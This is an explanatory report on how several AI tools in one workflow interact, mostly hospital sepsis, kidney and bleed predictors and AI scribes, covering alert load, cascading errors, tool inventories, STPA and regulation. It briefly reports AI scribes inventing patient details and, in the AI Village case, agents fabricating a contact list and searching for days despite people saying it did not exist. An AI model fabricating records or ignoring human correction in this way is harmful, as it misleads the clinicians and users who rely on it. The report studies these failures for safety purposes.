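# Interactions between multiple AI tools operating in one workflow

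## What changes when several AI tools share a workflow

Organisations increasingly use several AI tools in one piece of work, side by side or in sequence, but developers and buyers mostly test each tool alone. A tool is one AI system with its own purpose and validation, such as a model that predicts an illness, a program that reads scans, or an agent (a language model that acts through software over several steps to complete a task). A workflow is the sequence of steps by which people and tools get the work done. Two tools interact when the effect of one depends on the presence or behaviour of the other. Interactions can make a group of tools fail even though each passed its own test, and they can also make the group better than any one member. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, financial markets and experiments with AI agents.

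### One patient and four tools

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 70-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department after a fall at home, feverish and confused. One predictor recalculates her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, every 15 minutes. Another estimates her chance of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next 48 hours. Software checks her head scan for bleeding, and an AI scribe drafts a record from her conversation with the doctor. Many hospitals already have most of these tools. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* summarised a survey of 43 health systems in which every respondent had taken steps to adopt AI note-writing, 90% had at least partly deployed AI for imaging, and many used AI to spot risks such as early sepsis.

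Each of these tools has undergone some form of validation, a test of its accuracy or safety. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of a tool's alerts that are correct, which depends on both the tool and the condition's prevalence (how common it is).

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 5% of patients have the condition. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have it, and the tool flags 45 of them. Of the 950 who do not, it wrongly flags 5%, or about 47.5. So:

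positive predictive value = 45 / (45 + 47.5) ≈ 49%

About half the alerts are wrong, even though the tool has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On a ward where only 1% of patients have the condition, about 15% of its alerts would be correct.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that used the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity then ranged from 83% to 96%, but positive predictive value was only 13% to 26%, because sepsis occurred in just 1.8% to 6.4% of the encounters they analysed. They found that the tool performed better than its predecessor, and they also compared it with when clinicians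 first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. They did not set out to measure whether fewer patients died. Other AI tools may well have been running in those hospitals, but the analysis does not account for them.

The evidence is thinner for kidney-injury predictors. Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, found 13 eligible studies. These mostly report a different measure, the AUROC, which is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a random patient who will develop the condition than to a random patient who will not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored between 0.72 and 0.99 on data from the places that built them, and between 0.58 and 0.87 on data from other places or later periods. Only one study included a prospective test, and none examined whether acting on the alerts changed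 patients' outcomes.

*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial bleed detector on 2,153 emergency head scans in Geneva. Sensitivity was 84%, specificity 94.4% and positive predictive value 73.2%, which was helped by a prevalence of 15.4%. The researchers kept the results hidden from radiologists and the tool's notifications switched off. This was a sound way to measure accuracy, but it meant the study could not show how the notifications would affect a radiologist's work during a night shift.

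In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) replayed 142 consultations through three commercial note-writing products and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. Failures clustered in allergies, medication and invented patient identities, and some notes of telephone calls described physical examinations that could not have taken place. The exact rate deserves little weight because the share of sampled notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict a standard the reviewers applied. The products had no access to patient records, which hospital installations often provide, and no doctor or other software acted on the notes.

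### Four kinds of link

Tools can compete for one person's attention, usually through alert stacking, in which alerts from several tools reach the same person about the same case or in the same period. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Mitchell said hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate each one, which pulled nurses away from patients already flagged as high risk. Kaiser Permanente, which owns the hospital, responded that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously. Whatever the exact rate, a false alarm about one patient takes time from another, and false alarms accumulate as a ward adds tools.

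Tools can also advise on the same decision. For the woman in the emergency department, a sepsis alert is a reason to start antibiotics and fluids at once, while a kidney alert is a reason to avoid drugs that damage the kidneys, including some antibiotics. Both alerts may be correct. Scientific American describes a similar real case involving only one tool. A sepsis flag led a charge nurse in Nevada to order fluids for an elderly woman, but the nurse at the bedside, Adam Hart, saw a dialysis catheter and refused, because fluid that her kidneys could not clear might end up in her lungs. A doctor stepped in and chose a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Hart had noticed the kidney problem himself. A second predictor on the ward might have raised it as a competing alert, and someone would still have had to choose between the two.

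When AI tools work in a chain, an upstream tool produces output that a downstream tool uses. Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University said in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that model outputs "rarely stand alone" and that a drafted note is later used for insurance claims, medication checks and future visits. If the note-writing tool leaves out a penicillin allergy and nobody corrects the draft, a downstream program that checks prescriptions against the note has no basis for flagging a penicillin prescription. This is a cascading error, a mistake by one tool that causes further mistakes by the tools or people relying on it.

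In the remaining kind of link, the tools act on something they share, such as a patient, a market, a budget or a dataset, and each responds to changes the others made. They don't need to exchange messages or have a person in common. The standard example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another's trades.

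Two tools can be linked in several of these ways at once. The sepsis and kidney predictors compete for the same nurse's attention and affect the same prescription and the same patient's blood results, even though neither reads the other's output.

### Why separate validation does not settle the joint result

Anyone who tests a single tool assumes that its inputs will resemble those in the test, that the user will have a certain amount of time to spend on its output, and that its surroundings will stay the same. Other tools in the workflow can break all of these assumptions, even when those tools work correctly.

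When AI tools share a workflow, some of their inputs come from other tools, and the clearest measurement of how this affects results is in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) split the diagnosis of abdominal pain into three steps: gathering information, interpreting laboratory results and naming the disease. They had eight language models each do all three steps alone on half of their 2,380 patient records, and picked the best model for each step. They then combined those models into one system and ran it on the other half. It named the right disease in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a top-scoring combination that was not chosen this way. Its diagnoses were more accurate than those of only two of the 25 other combinations and one of the eight models working alone.

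The result is partly explained by how the researchers chose the winners. The model that ranked first at diagnosis scored 78% using information it had requested and interpreted itself, but in the combined system it had to work from another model's choice of tests. The researchers had also picked the information-gatherer for covering the recommended examinations with few tests, a ratio that was unrelated to diagnostic accuracy across the systems. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would score differently, but a buyer who builds a chain from the top entry in each category is using the same selection method.

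Workload is harder to study because the usual way of measuring accuracy removes it. In Geneva, for example, the notifications were turned off. Wong and colleagues did look at alert volume, and calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would cut it substantially without making the remaining alerts more accurate, but they considered only sepsis alerts. A nurse who can check ten sepsis alerts in a shift may not manage that many when three other systems are also sending alerts. The sepsis tool's benefit would then fall, even though its sensitivity stayed at 60%. Even when a tool is used alone, its accuracy figures do not establish what happens once its output influences a human reader, as *The accuracy–utility gap* argues about AI in pathology.

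The least visible assumption is that a tool's surroundings stay the same. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if, among other things, a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help produce the recorded case it predicted. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the tool's accuracy, but they think the effect was limited because sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and the new model only replaced an older alert. If a hospital then added a kidney predictor that made doctors slower to give antibiotics, recorded sepsis could fall with no change in infections, and the sepsis tool's measured accuracy would change although nobody had modified the tool. In simulations, hospital models have impaired one another's performance in a similar way.

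Hospitals still need to validate each tool separately to learn whether it works at all, and the kidney results show how often performance drops at a new site. But separate validation doesn't show how tools perform together, which few people have studied. Axios reports that hundreds of health AI tools advertise accuracy above 90%, while most have been tested only in isolation. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, concludes from the literature that capable components can interact in ways that make the whole system less reliable, as errors and assumptions pass from one component to the next.

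A vendor is badly placed to run the missing test because it cannot know which other products a buyer has installed. The buyer would have to run it, but buyers are not well equipped to do so. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes a survey of more than two dozen health-system leaders that found significant gaps in validation and in testing environments. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that more than 90% of health systems in the same survey had deployed AI from outside suppliers.

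### Why people combine tools anyway

The simplest reason to use several AI tools is specialisation. A bleed detector only checks for bleeding, so a hospital that also wants help with sepsis needs another tool. Matthew Anderson, chief medical information officer at the Arizona health system HonorHealth, told TechTarget that "one vendor just does not make sense", because even Epic cannot serve every specialty in every location.

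Adding AI tools can also widen coverage, which can bring real benefit. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* compared one hospital's scans before and after it introduced AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. On scans ordered for other reasons, the share with a reported clot rose from 0.35% to 0.63%. Other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the rise, and the tool never analysed about a fifth of the eligible scans. Still, a radiologist reading a scan for another purpose can easily overlook a small clot, and a tool that looks only for clots can help catch it.

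People often misjudge how much a second check helps. Suppose two readers each miss 16% of bleeds. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 2.6% of bleeds, but if they miss the same cases, the second reader will catch none of the bleeds the first missed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) states that a second reasoner reduces error only insofar as it fails differently from the first.

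The Geneva data allow a rough check of how far that condition holds. The trainee radiologists missed 12 of the 331 bleeds. The software missed 16% of bleeds overall, so it would have missed about two of those 12 if its errors were unrelated to the trainees'. It missed six. Such errors are called correlated, meaning that two readers miss the same cases more often than they would by chance, although 12 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The software would still have caught the other six, but someone would have had to dismiss 101 false alarms. The senior radiologists who reviewed every scan caught all 12 without it, so whether the software is worth adding as a second check depends on who else is already checking.

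Two AI systems may make the same mistakes more often than a person and an AI system do. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases. Pairs of systems both passed or both failed a case 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% if their failures had been independent, and all seven failed the same 11 cases. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority picked the same wrong answer. Because these cases are unusually hard, the benchmark probably overstates how often systems fail together on routine work, but hard cases are the ones for which a doctor wants a second opinion.

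### How many tools run at once

The available counts for hospitals are rough. In 2026, Becker's Hospital Review asked the 25 largest US health systems about their AI, and five answered (*‘Depth over breadth’*).

| Health system | Reported count |
|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 466 algorithms, in use or in development |
| NYU Langone Health | 120 models running, 153 more in development |
| Advocate Health | more than 100 "use cases" |
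| Universal Health Services | more than 50 applications |
| UPMC | more than 30 applications |

The rows are not comparable because there is no common definition of a use case, as Andy Crowder, Advocate's chief digital and AI officer, pointed out. Universal Health Services said its figure would run into the thousands if it counted pilots and each hospital's installation separately. These are also very large organisations that chose to reply. A broader 2026 survey of executives at 120 US health systems found that half used three or more AI applications, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Which radiology AI tools are the Dutch using clinically?* reported that Dutch radiology departments with any AI ran one product on average in 2020 and three in 2022. Advocate now uses 15 algorithms for imaging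 alone.

The useful number for judging interactions would be how many tools affect one patient or send alerts to one nurse. Organisation-wide totals don't show this, and they include many tools that handle billing or scheduling and are never used on wards. Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health, told TechTarget that organisations will use "tens to hundreds" of algorithms, and that a central system for monitoring them all remains "a big unmet gap".

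## Listing the tools, the links between them and who is responsible

To test a group of AI tools together, people first need to know which tools are in the group and how each can affect the others. For one ward, a spreadsheet that lists the tools and maps the links between them is enough. It is also a sensible place to record who is responsible for each.

### Making the list

Slides from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, list an inventory of current AI tools as the first step in writing an AI policy. Compiling one is difficult because many tools come inside other products, such as a records system or a scanner. To find them, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) suggests that IT staff monitor network traffic for calls to known cloud AI services, search the software inventory for machine-learning packages, and compare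 the hospital's medical devices with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) published list of AI devices. It also suggests reviewing any exceptions the hospital has granted for particular uses of AI.

These searches could still miss a model that runs inside the hospital's records system and calls no outside service. Someone therefore also has to ask each vendor which features use AI and ask ward staff which alerts they receive.

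Staff may also use tools that nobody approved. In Aspen Medical's *Governing the AI stack* (2026), Katrina Sanders, the healthcare company's chief medical officer, describes an audit that concluded a clinician had used an AI scribe without authorisation. The clinician denied it and said their notes had improved because of reflective practice. There was no audit trail, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had used the tool. An inventory should therefore allow entries marked "possible, unconfirmed".

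For each tool, the list should record:

- **Inputs**, down to the data field. "Latest creatinine value" is useful and "blood results" is not, because two tools may share one field and nothing else. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.)
- **Outputs**, and every place they go.
- **Users**, meaning the people who see the output.
- **Actions**, both those the tool takes itself and those people take because of it.
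- **Version**, including settings. A sepsis predictor set to catch 80% of cases sends more alerts than the same software set to catch 60%.
- **Owner**, a named person with the authority to switch the tool off.

The version entry goes out of date fastest. The FDA can approve a maker's plan for future changes to an AI device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application. A hospital will hear of them in time only if its contract requires notice. The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers sample contract wording that requires the vendor to give 30 days' notice of changes to the model, install each update in a test environment first, and let the customer delay or reject it.

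### Marking the links

The next step is to mark every pair of tools that shares a person, a decision, a data field or a limit. A limit is anything finite that both tools draw on, such as beds, a nurse's hours, a budget or the amount of fluid a patient can safely receive.

Shared data are easy to overlook when the tools exchange no messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including files that both can read and write. It gives an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in a shared digital environment. OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a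 matching name. Agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A diagram of the messages between the agents would have left out the shared folder.

Unplanned links like these may be the most common kind. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, but agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

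The number of pairs grows quickly. A set of n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 tools make 6 pairs, 30 make 435, and the 120 models that NYU Langone reported running would make 7,140. It is more practical to start with one ward or one type of patient and include only the tools that can affect them.

### The map for one patient

For the feverish, confused woman in the emergency department, the list might look like this. The details are invented and would differ between products.

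| Tool | Inputs | Output and users | What people do next | Version and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis predictor | Vital signs, creatinine, other blood results | Alert to nurse and emergency doctor | Take cultures, give antibiotics and fluids | Version 2, set to catch 60% of cases; head of sepsis committee |
| Kidney-injury predictor | Creatinine, urine output, drug orders, home medicines | Alert to emergency doctor and pharmacist | Avoid drugs that harm the kidneys, review fluids | Version 1.4; lead kidney specialist |
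| Bleed detector | Head scan | Flag to radiologist, message to emergency doctor | Read the scan sooner, consider a follow-up scan | Version 3.1; head of radiology |
| AI scribe | Recorded conversation | Draft note for emergency doctor | Correct and sign the note | Vendor updates monthly; chief medical information officer |

Four tools make six pairs:

| Pair | Shared decision | Shared data field | Shared limit |
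|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis and kidney | Which antibiotic, how much fluid | Creatinine | Fluid the patient can tolerate |
| Kidney and scribe | Which drugs to stop | Home medicines, if staff copy them from the note | None |
| Sepsis and scribe | None | Symptoms, if the predictor reads notes | None |
| Kidney and bleed | Whether to inject contrast dye for a follow-up scan | None | None |
| Sepsis and bleed | Whether to scan or treat first | None | Staff time in the first hour |
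| Bleed and scribe | None | None | None |

The table has no column for a shared person because the emergency doctor receives something from all four tools. When one person appears in every pair, that link does not help to choose between pairs, so the hospital should estimate that person's total load instead.

It helps to rank the other links by how serious the harm could be, whether the two outputs can conflict, and whether anyone would notice a problem in time. The sepsis and kidney predictors should be tested together first, because they can give conflicting advice about a dangerous illness and are linked in a way that neither vendor designed. If a sepsis alert leads the doctor to order an antibiotic, the order becomes an input to the kidney predictor and may raise its score.

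The kidney predictor and the scribe come next. If the woman mentions that she takes ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys, and the scribe leaves it out, the kidney predictor will underestimate her risk, and nobody is likely to notice the omission. The sepsis predictor and the scribe need a test only if the predictor reads notes, which the vendor should be able to confirm by email. In the two remaining pairs that involve the bleed detector and a shared decision, doctors already make the same choices without AI, so a written rule may be enough. The bleed detector and the scribe can be left alone for now.

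A map that shows only pairs of tools can miss longer paths. If the scribe omits the ibuprofen, the kidney predictor may not raise an alert, and the doctor may then follow the sepsis alert and choose an antibiotic that harms the kidneys. The person making the map should follow each output through the people and records it reaches until it stops affecting the patient. In a radiology example from the American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), a flag for a suspected bleed may reorder the radiologist's worklist, alert emergency staff by phone, fill a separate dashboard and create tasks in the patient's record. The guide recommends documenting which systems receive the flag, how they set priorities and who must follow up.

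### What telephone engineers learned

Engineers who added features to telephone networks in the early 1990s ran into a similar problem. Call forwarding can send a caller to another number when the line is busy. Call waiting plays a tone so that the person already on the phone can take the new call. Each works alone, but if a subscriber has both and a call arrives while the line is busy, both features are supposed to handle it, and the network needs a way to choose between them. This is a feature interaction, in which separately developed parts behave unexpectedly when combined.

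*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) applies the idea to systems built from several machine-learning models. It first gives an example from ordinary software, in which one blog plugin replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another turns ":]" into a smiley face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag and the forecast never appears. An engineer who compared precise descriptions of the two plugins could see the overlap and set the order in which they run.

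A learned model has no description that gives the correct output for every input. Developers often use machine learning because they cannot write one, and they accept that the model will sometimes be wrong. A sepsis predictor set to catch 60% of cases may be working as intended when it misses one, whereas a tax program that miscalculates a deduction has a bug. Without such a description, an engineer cannot work out on paper how two learned models will behave together.

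Missing specifications also make it hard to assign blame. Kästner and colleagues discuss an image-captioning system that produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it. One model had detected a blender with low confidence, a second had written an odd sentence using the word, and a third had picked that sentence from 500 candidates. It isn't obvious which of the three a developer should fix, particularly because improving one model can make the final caption worse.

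They still think partial descriptions are useful, because engineers can compare what two models are for and which resources they use, much as the pair table does. But they expect inspection to find only some interactions between learned models, and put more weight on designing the system to cope with the rest. Designers can isolate parts from one another or set a default for conflicts, as when a self-driving car takes the lowest speed that any of its components suggests. They support this with examples and experience with older software rather than an experiment of their own, but the examples are persuasive. The default is the hardest part to apply in the emergency department. A slower car is usually safer, but giving less fluid may protect a patient with failing kidneys and endanger one with sepsis.

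### Finding conflicting instructions with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for examining a high-priority pair more closely. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for complex engineered systems, and she and John Thomas set out the steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so it can find accidents in which every part works as designed.

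The analyst starts with the losses to prevent, here death or lasting kidney damage, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that an infection goes untreated for too long. Another is that the patient receives more fluid, or more of a harmful drug, than her kidneys can handle.

The analyst then draws the control structure. The sepsis and kidney predictors send alerts to clinicians, clinicians treat the patient, and blood results and urine output return to the predictors and clinicians as feedback. Each alert or treatment is a control action, and the analyst asks when it would be hazardous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon or continue it too long.

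| Control action | Hazardous if missing | Hazardous if given | Hazardous timing or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert: start antibiotics and fluids | The patient has sepsis and nobody has noticed | The usual fluid dose is more than her kidneys can clear | The alert repeats after treatment and prompts a second dose of fluid |
| Kidney alert: avoid harmful drugs, review fluids | The patient is receiving a drug that is damaging her kidneys | The doctor stops an antibiotic and has no substitute ready | The alert arrives after the first dose, or remains after her kidneys recover |

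To find conflicts, the analyst looks for a patient condition in which both alerts would be appropriate but clinicians could not follow both as written. Sepsis with failing kidneys is one example.

When there are several controllers, a necessary step can also be missed. A pharmacist may stop an antibiotic after the kidney alert and expect the doctor to choose another, while the doctor believes the first is still running. The sepsis predictor might not alert again if the hospital silences repeat alerts for eight hours.

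In the last step, the analyst works out how each hazardous action could happen. The two alerts may go to different people, or the kidney predictor may depend on creatinine, which can take a day or more to rise after an injury. These causes lead to specific requirements. For example, the kidney alert could show that a sepsis alert is active and offer a safer antibiotic, and anyone stopping an antibiotic could be required to first order a replacement or record why the patient does not need one.

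STPA doesn't estimate how often any of this would happen, and its results depend on whether the people doing the analysis know the ward. It is too slow to apply to hundreds of pairs, but it seems well worth the time for the one or two at the top of the map, since it can reveal a conflict before it affects any patient.

### What the current rules require

The FDA mostly reviews AI devices one product at a time. The American Medical Association explains that a low- to moderate-risk device can gain clearance if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and that clinical testing is not always necessary.

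The FDA's 2017 guidance on interoperable devices is more relevant because it covers devices that exchange and use information through an electronic interface. It recommends that makers assess the interface's risks, test it and tell users how to connect other products safely. However, two prediction tools that exchange no information can still conflict over an antibiotic, and neither maker would have an interface between them to assess. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that makers of AI devices describe the product's inputs, outputs and place in the clinical workflow. Neither document makes a hospital responsible for its particular combination of tools. Software that only drafts notes generally falls outside the FDA's device rules.

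The European Union's AI Act addresses interactions more directly. Under the text adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must document how the system interacts with other AI systems, where applicable. The provider must also analyse these interactions, where relevant, when it monitors the system after sale. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. The deployer, here the hospital, must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs. If the system appears to present a risk, the hospital must suspend its use and inform the provider.

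These duties still apply to one system at a time. The rule on components requires an agreement when one company builds another's model into its product, but not when two vendors' products merely run on the same ward. The hospital is a deployer of each product and has two sets of instructions to follow, but no article plainly requires it to assess the two together. It takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a tool's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, but not if it only switches on a second, unmodified tool.

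An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has also postponed the duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices under the later date.

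US hospitals also have newer guidance written for them, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* recommends a formal governance structure, a designated leader with technical expertise, local monitoring, and contracts that specify who does the monitoring. It covers AI embedded in other products and mentions "unforeseen interactions within the healthcare environment" as a possible source of error, but it doesn't recommend checking tools in combination.

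In May, CHAI (2026) released playbooks on eight subjects, including risk assessment and management of outside suppliers. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification soon afterwards. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes it as applying to healthcare organisations, not individual tools. That scope would suit a requirement on combinations of tools, but none of the certification's five headings mentions them.

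The missing owner is easiest to see in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's table of responsibilities, which makes someone accountable for each of 36 activities, from justifying a purchase to destroying old data. For validation and performance monitoring, that person is the tool's "business owner". In the emergency department, the sepsis committee would answer for the sepsis predictor and the kidney specialists for theirs. The chief information officer is accountable for technical integration, but that could mean only that both products run and receive the right data. No row covers what happens when both alerts reach the same doctor. Duke-Margolis (2026) likewise calls for clear ownership of risks across "the tool's entire lifecycle", but this advice addresses only one tool at a time.

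### Who should answer for the combination

There are good reasons to leave the duties with makers. A maker knows how its model was built and can correct it and send the correction to every customer. Many hospitals lack the staff and test environments to evaluate even one product, and the paperwork from a new duty could lead a small hospital to turn down a useful tool. Makers might also use the hospital's duty to excuse defects in their own products. Separately developed software also often works together. Kästner and colleagues point out that dividing a system imperfectly into parts usually works in practice, and that most plugins coexist well.

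The argument for placing a duty on the organisation that combines the tools is that it knows how they are used and can change this. Only the hospital knows which products it runs, who receives their alerts, what settings it chose and how many nurses are working. It can also send an alert to someone else or switch a tool off. Sanders argues in Aspen Medical's article that the unit of risk is the whole "AI stack", the set of tools operating together. She proposes that organisations declare their use of AI, provide evidence for it or explain why evidence is lacking, and prepare a fallback for when a tool fails. A hospital could take these sensible steps now, but it could complete all three separately for each tool without ever examining two together, so her proposals don't ensure that anyone assesses the stack as a whole.

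Reid and colleagues make a stronger argument, although they offer no policy recommendations. Some failures have no decisive step because the harm arises from several actions that were each reasonable, so an investigator who looks for the faulty product may not find one. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on identifying a single cause. Financial regulators already make firms that run trading algorithms responsible for testing them and shutting them down.

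Falk (2025), in *Conductor Needed for Healthcare’s Growing AI Orchestra*, instead imagines giving part of the job to software. An AI "chief resident" would combine the advice of several specialised AI tools, report their disagreements and answer to the attending physician. Reporting disagreements would be valuable, but relying on this arrangement for accountability is less convincing. The chief resident would be one more tool on the map with errors of its own, and the attending physician usually has no control over which versions the hospital installs.

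On balance, the organisation that combines the tools should be responsible for the combination, provided that the tools' makers have to give it a precise list of inputs and outputs, known conflicts with other kinds of tool, and notice of changes. Where a small hospital runs several predictors inside one company's records system, that company can see more of the combination than the hospital, so it should do more of the checking. The hospital can start by naming an owner for each high-priority row of its pair table. For the sepsis and kidney predictors, the owner should be someone with authority over both departments, such as the chief medical officer, because neither tool's owner can change the other's alerts.

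That authority does not extend beyond the hospital. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: systems governed by one organisation, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. They warn that an organisation may think it controls a whole system when a customer or supplier is using an agent at the other end. If an insurer's AI uses the scribe's note to decide a claim, the hospital can correct the note but has no control over the insurer's model. The map should still show the link, any contract that covers it, and the person at the hospital who will hear about a problem.

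## Estimating and reducing the combined number of alerts

The emergency doctor in the example gets output from all four tools. Before the hospital adds a fifth, it can estimate how many alerts the doctor will get in a shift and how many will be wrong. The calculation is short, but it uses two quantities that people often confuse.

### Expected false alarms and the chance of at least one

Suppose ten tools check every scan, and each wrongly flags 5% of normal scans. The expected number of false alarms on a normal scan is the sum of the ten rates:

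10 × 0.05 = 0.5

The chance that a normal scan gets at least one false alarm is lower, because some scans get two or more. If the tools err independently, each leaves a normal scan unflagged with probability 0.95, and all ten do so with probability 0.95^10. So:

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Diagnostic Imaging's *Too much of a good thing?* (2020) warned that ten algorithms with 5% false-positive rates would add up to "an unacceptable 50-percent false-positive rate", but the sum, 0.5, is the average number of false alarms per normal scan, not the share of normal scans that get one. That share would reach 50% only if no two tools ever wrongly flagged the same scan. The article also imagined 50 algorithms reading one head scan, for which adding the percentages would give an impossible 250%. Its worry was still justified, because with independent errors a normal scan would get 2.5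 false alarms on average, and about 92% of normal scans would get at least one.

For tools with false-alarm rates f₁ to fₙ, the general forms are:

expected false alarms = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

chance of at least one, if errors are independent = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

The first formula gives the expected number of false alarms however the tools' errors are related. The second, for the chance of at least one false alarm, is valid only if the errors are independent. Without independence, we know only that this chance lies between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates, which is between 5% and 50% for the ten tools. The expected number is the better measure of workload, since someone has to dismiss every alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is the share of normal cases that someone will recheck unnecessarily.

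### Three bleed detectors on the same scans

Measuring how far real tools depart from independence requires running several on the same patients. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) did this in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, using 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists had already reported on each scan. The researchers reviewed every scan that a radiologist or an algorithm had flagged, and confirmed 176 bleeds. They counted the other 3,726 scans as negative, including any with a bleed that both radiologists and all three algorithms had missed.

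On those negative scans, the three products gave 105, 94 and 39 false positives, 238 in total. If their errors were independent, about 233 scans would have had at least one. The actual number was at most 209, because the radiologists and algorithms together flagged only 209 negative scans. At least 29 of the 238 false positives were therefore repeats on a scan that another product had flagged, compared with about five if the errors were independent. The number of scans could be as low as about 170, if the radiologists' 38 false positives were all on scans that no product flagged.

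This comparison is uncertain because the study excluded tumours, but its breakdown of the false positives includes 31 marks on meningiomas, which are usually benign tumours of the membranes around the brain. If those marks are among the 238 flags but their scans are not among the 209, the evidence for overlap disappears. Assuming independence still gives a reasonable first estimate here, and if that estimate is wrong, it is probably a little too high.

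The products also had different weaknesses. Most of the first product's false marks (85 of 110) were on the falx, a normal fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or a nearby blood channel. The second often marked ordinary brain tissue, and 17 of its marks matched nothing the reviewers could identify. A radiologist who knows that the first product tends to mark the falx can dismiss those flags quickly, so its 105 false alarms may take less attention than the second product's 94, which were more varied.

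The tools also found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed. The best product, made by Aidoc, found six of them and gave 39 false positives. Adding the other two products to catch the remaining two bleeds does not seem worthwhile, because a hospital would get 199 more false positives, or about 100 for each extra bleed.

Järlevi and colleagues calculated that Aidoc's product would raise the first radiologist's sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0% and leave specificity at 99.4%. This assumes that the radiologist accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false one, which they call an idealised upper bound. At the other extreme, a radiologist who accepted every flag would go from 21 false positives to as many as 60, and the share of positive reports that were correct would fall from 89% to about 74%. Actual performance should fall between these extremes, and it could get worse as other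 tools add more flags.

### From one case to one shift

The expected number of alerts that one person receives in a shift is a sum over all the tools. For each tool, it is:

patients scored × alerts per patient × share of alerts sent to that person

The figures below are invented, for an emergency doctor who looks after 20 patients in a shift and receives every alert about them.

| Tool | Patients scored | Alerts per patient | Alerts per shift | Share correct | Correct alerts |
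|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis predictor | 20 | 0.15 | 3 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Kidney-injury predictor | 20 | 0.10 | 2 | 15% | 0.3 |
| Bleed detector | 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Total | | | 6 | 28% | 1.65 |

The scribe sends no alerts, but it adds 20 draft notes to check. The total of six alerts is the same whether or not the tools flag the same patients. The combined share of correct alerts is an average weighted by the number of alerts from each tool, so the two noisier tools bring it well below the bleed detector's 75%. A doctor who doesn't distinguish between the tools will find that roughly one alert in four is correct.

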